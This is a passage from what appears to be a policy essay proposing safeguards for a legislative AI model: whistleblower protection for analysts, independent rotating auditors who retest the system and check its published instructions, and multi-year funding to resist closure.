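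An analyst who is told to add a misleading instruction should also have a written right to report it to the board, and protection from dismissal for doing so. Davis's case shows that analysts can't assume ordinary civil service rules will help them.

**Audits.** The board should choose the auditor without input from the provider. The auditor should rerun the tests with new questions, confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use, and publish the results at the same time it gives them to the service. Changing auditors every few years would make it harder for an auditor to become friendly with the people it checks.

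None of this would stop a majority from cutting the assistant's funding. A multi-year contract, like TAB's, would make a sudden closure more expensive, and broad use would make closure less popular. OTA had influential supporters, but most members had never needed it. An assistant that answers new members' questions as readily as committee chairs' would have defenders in every office.
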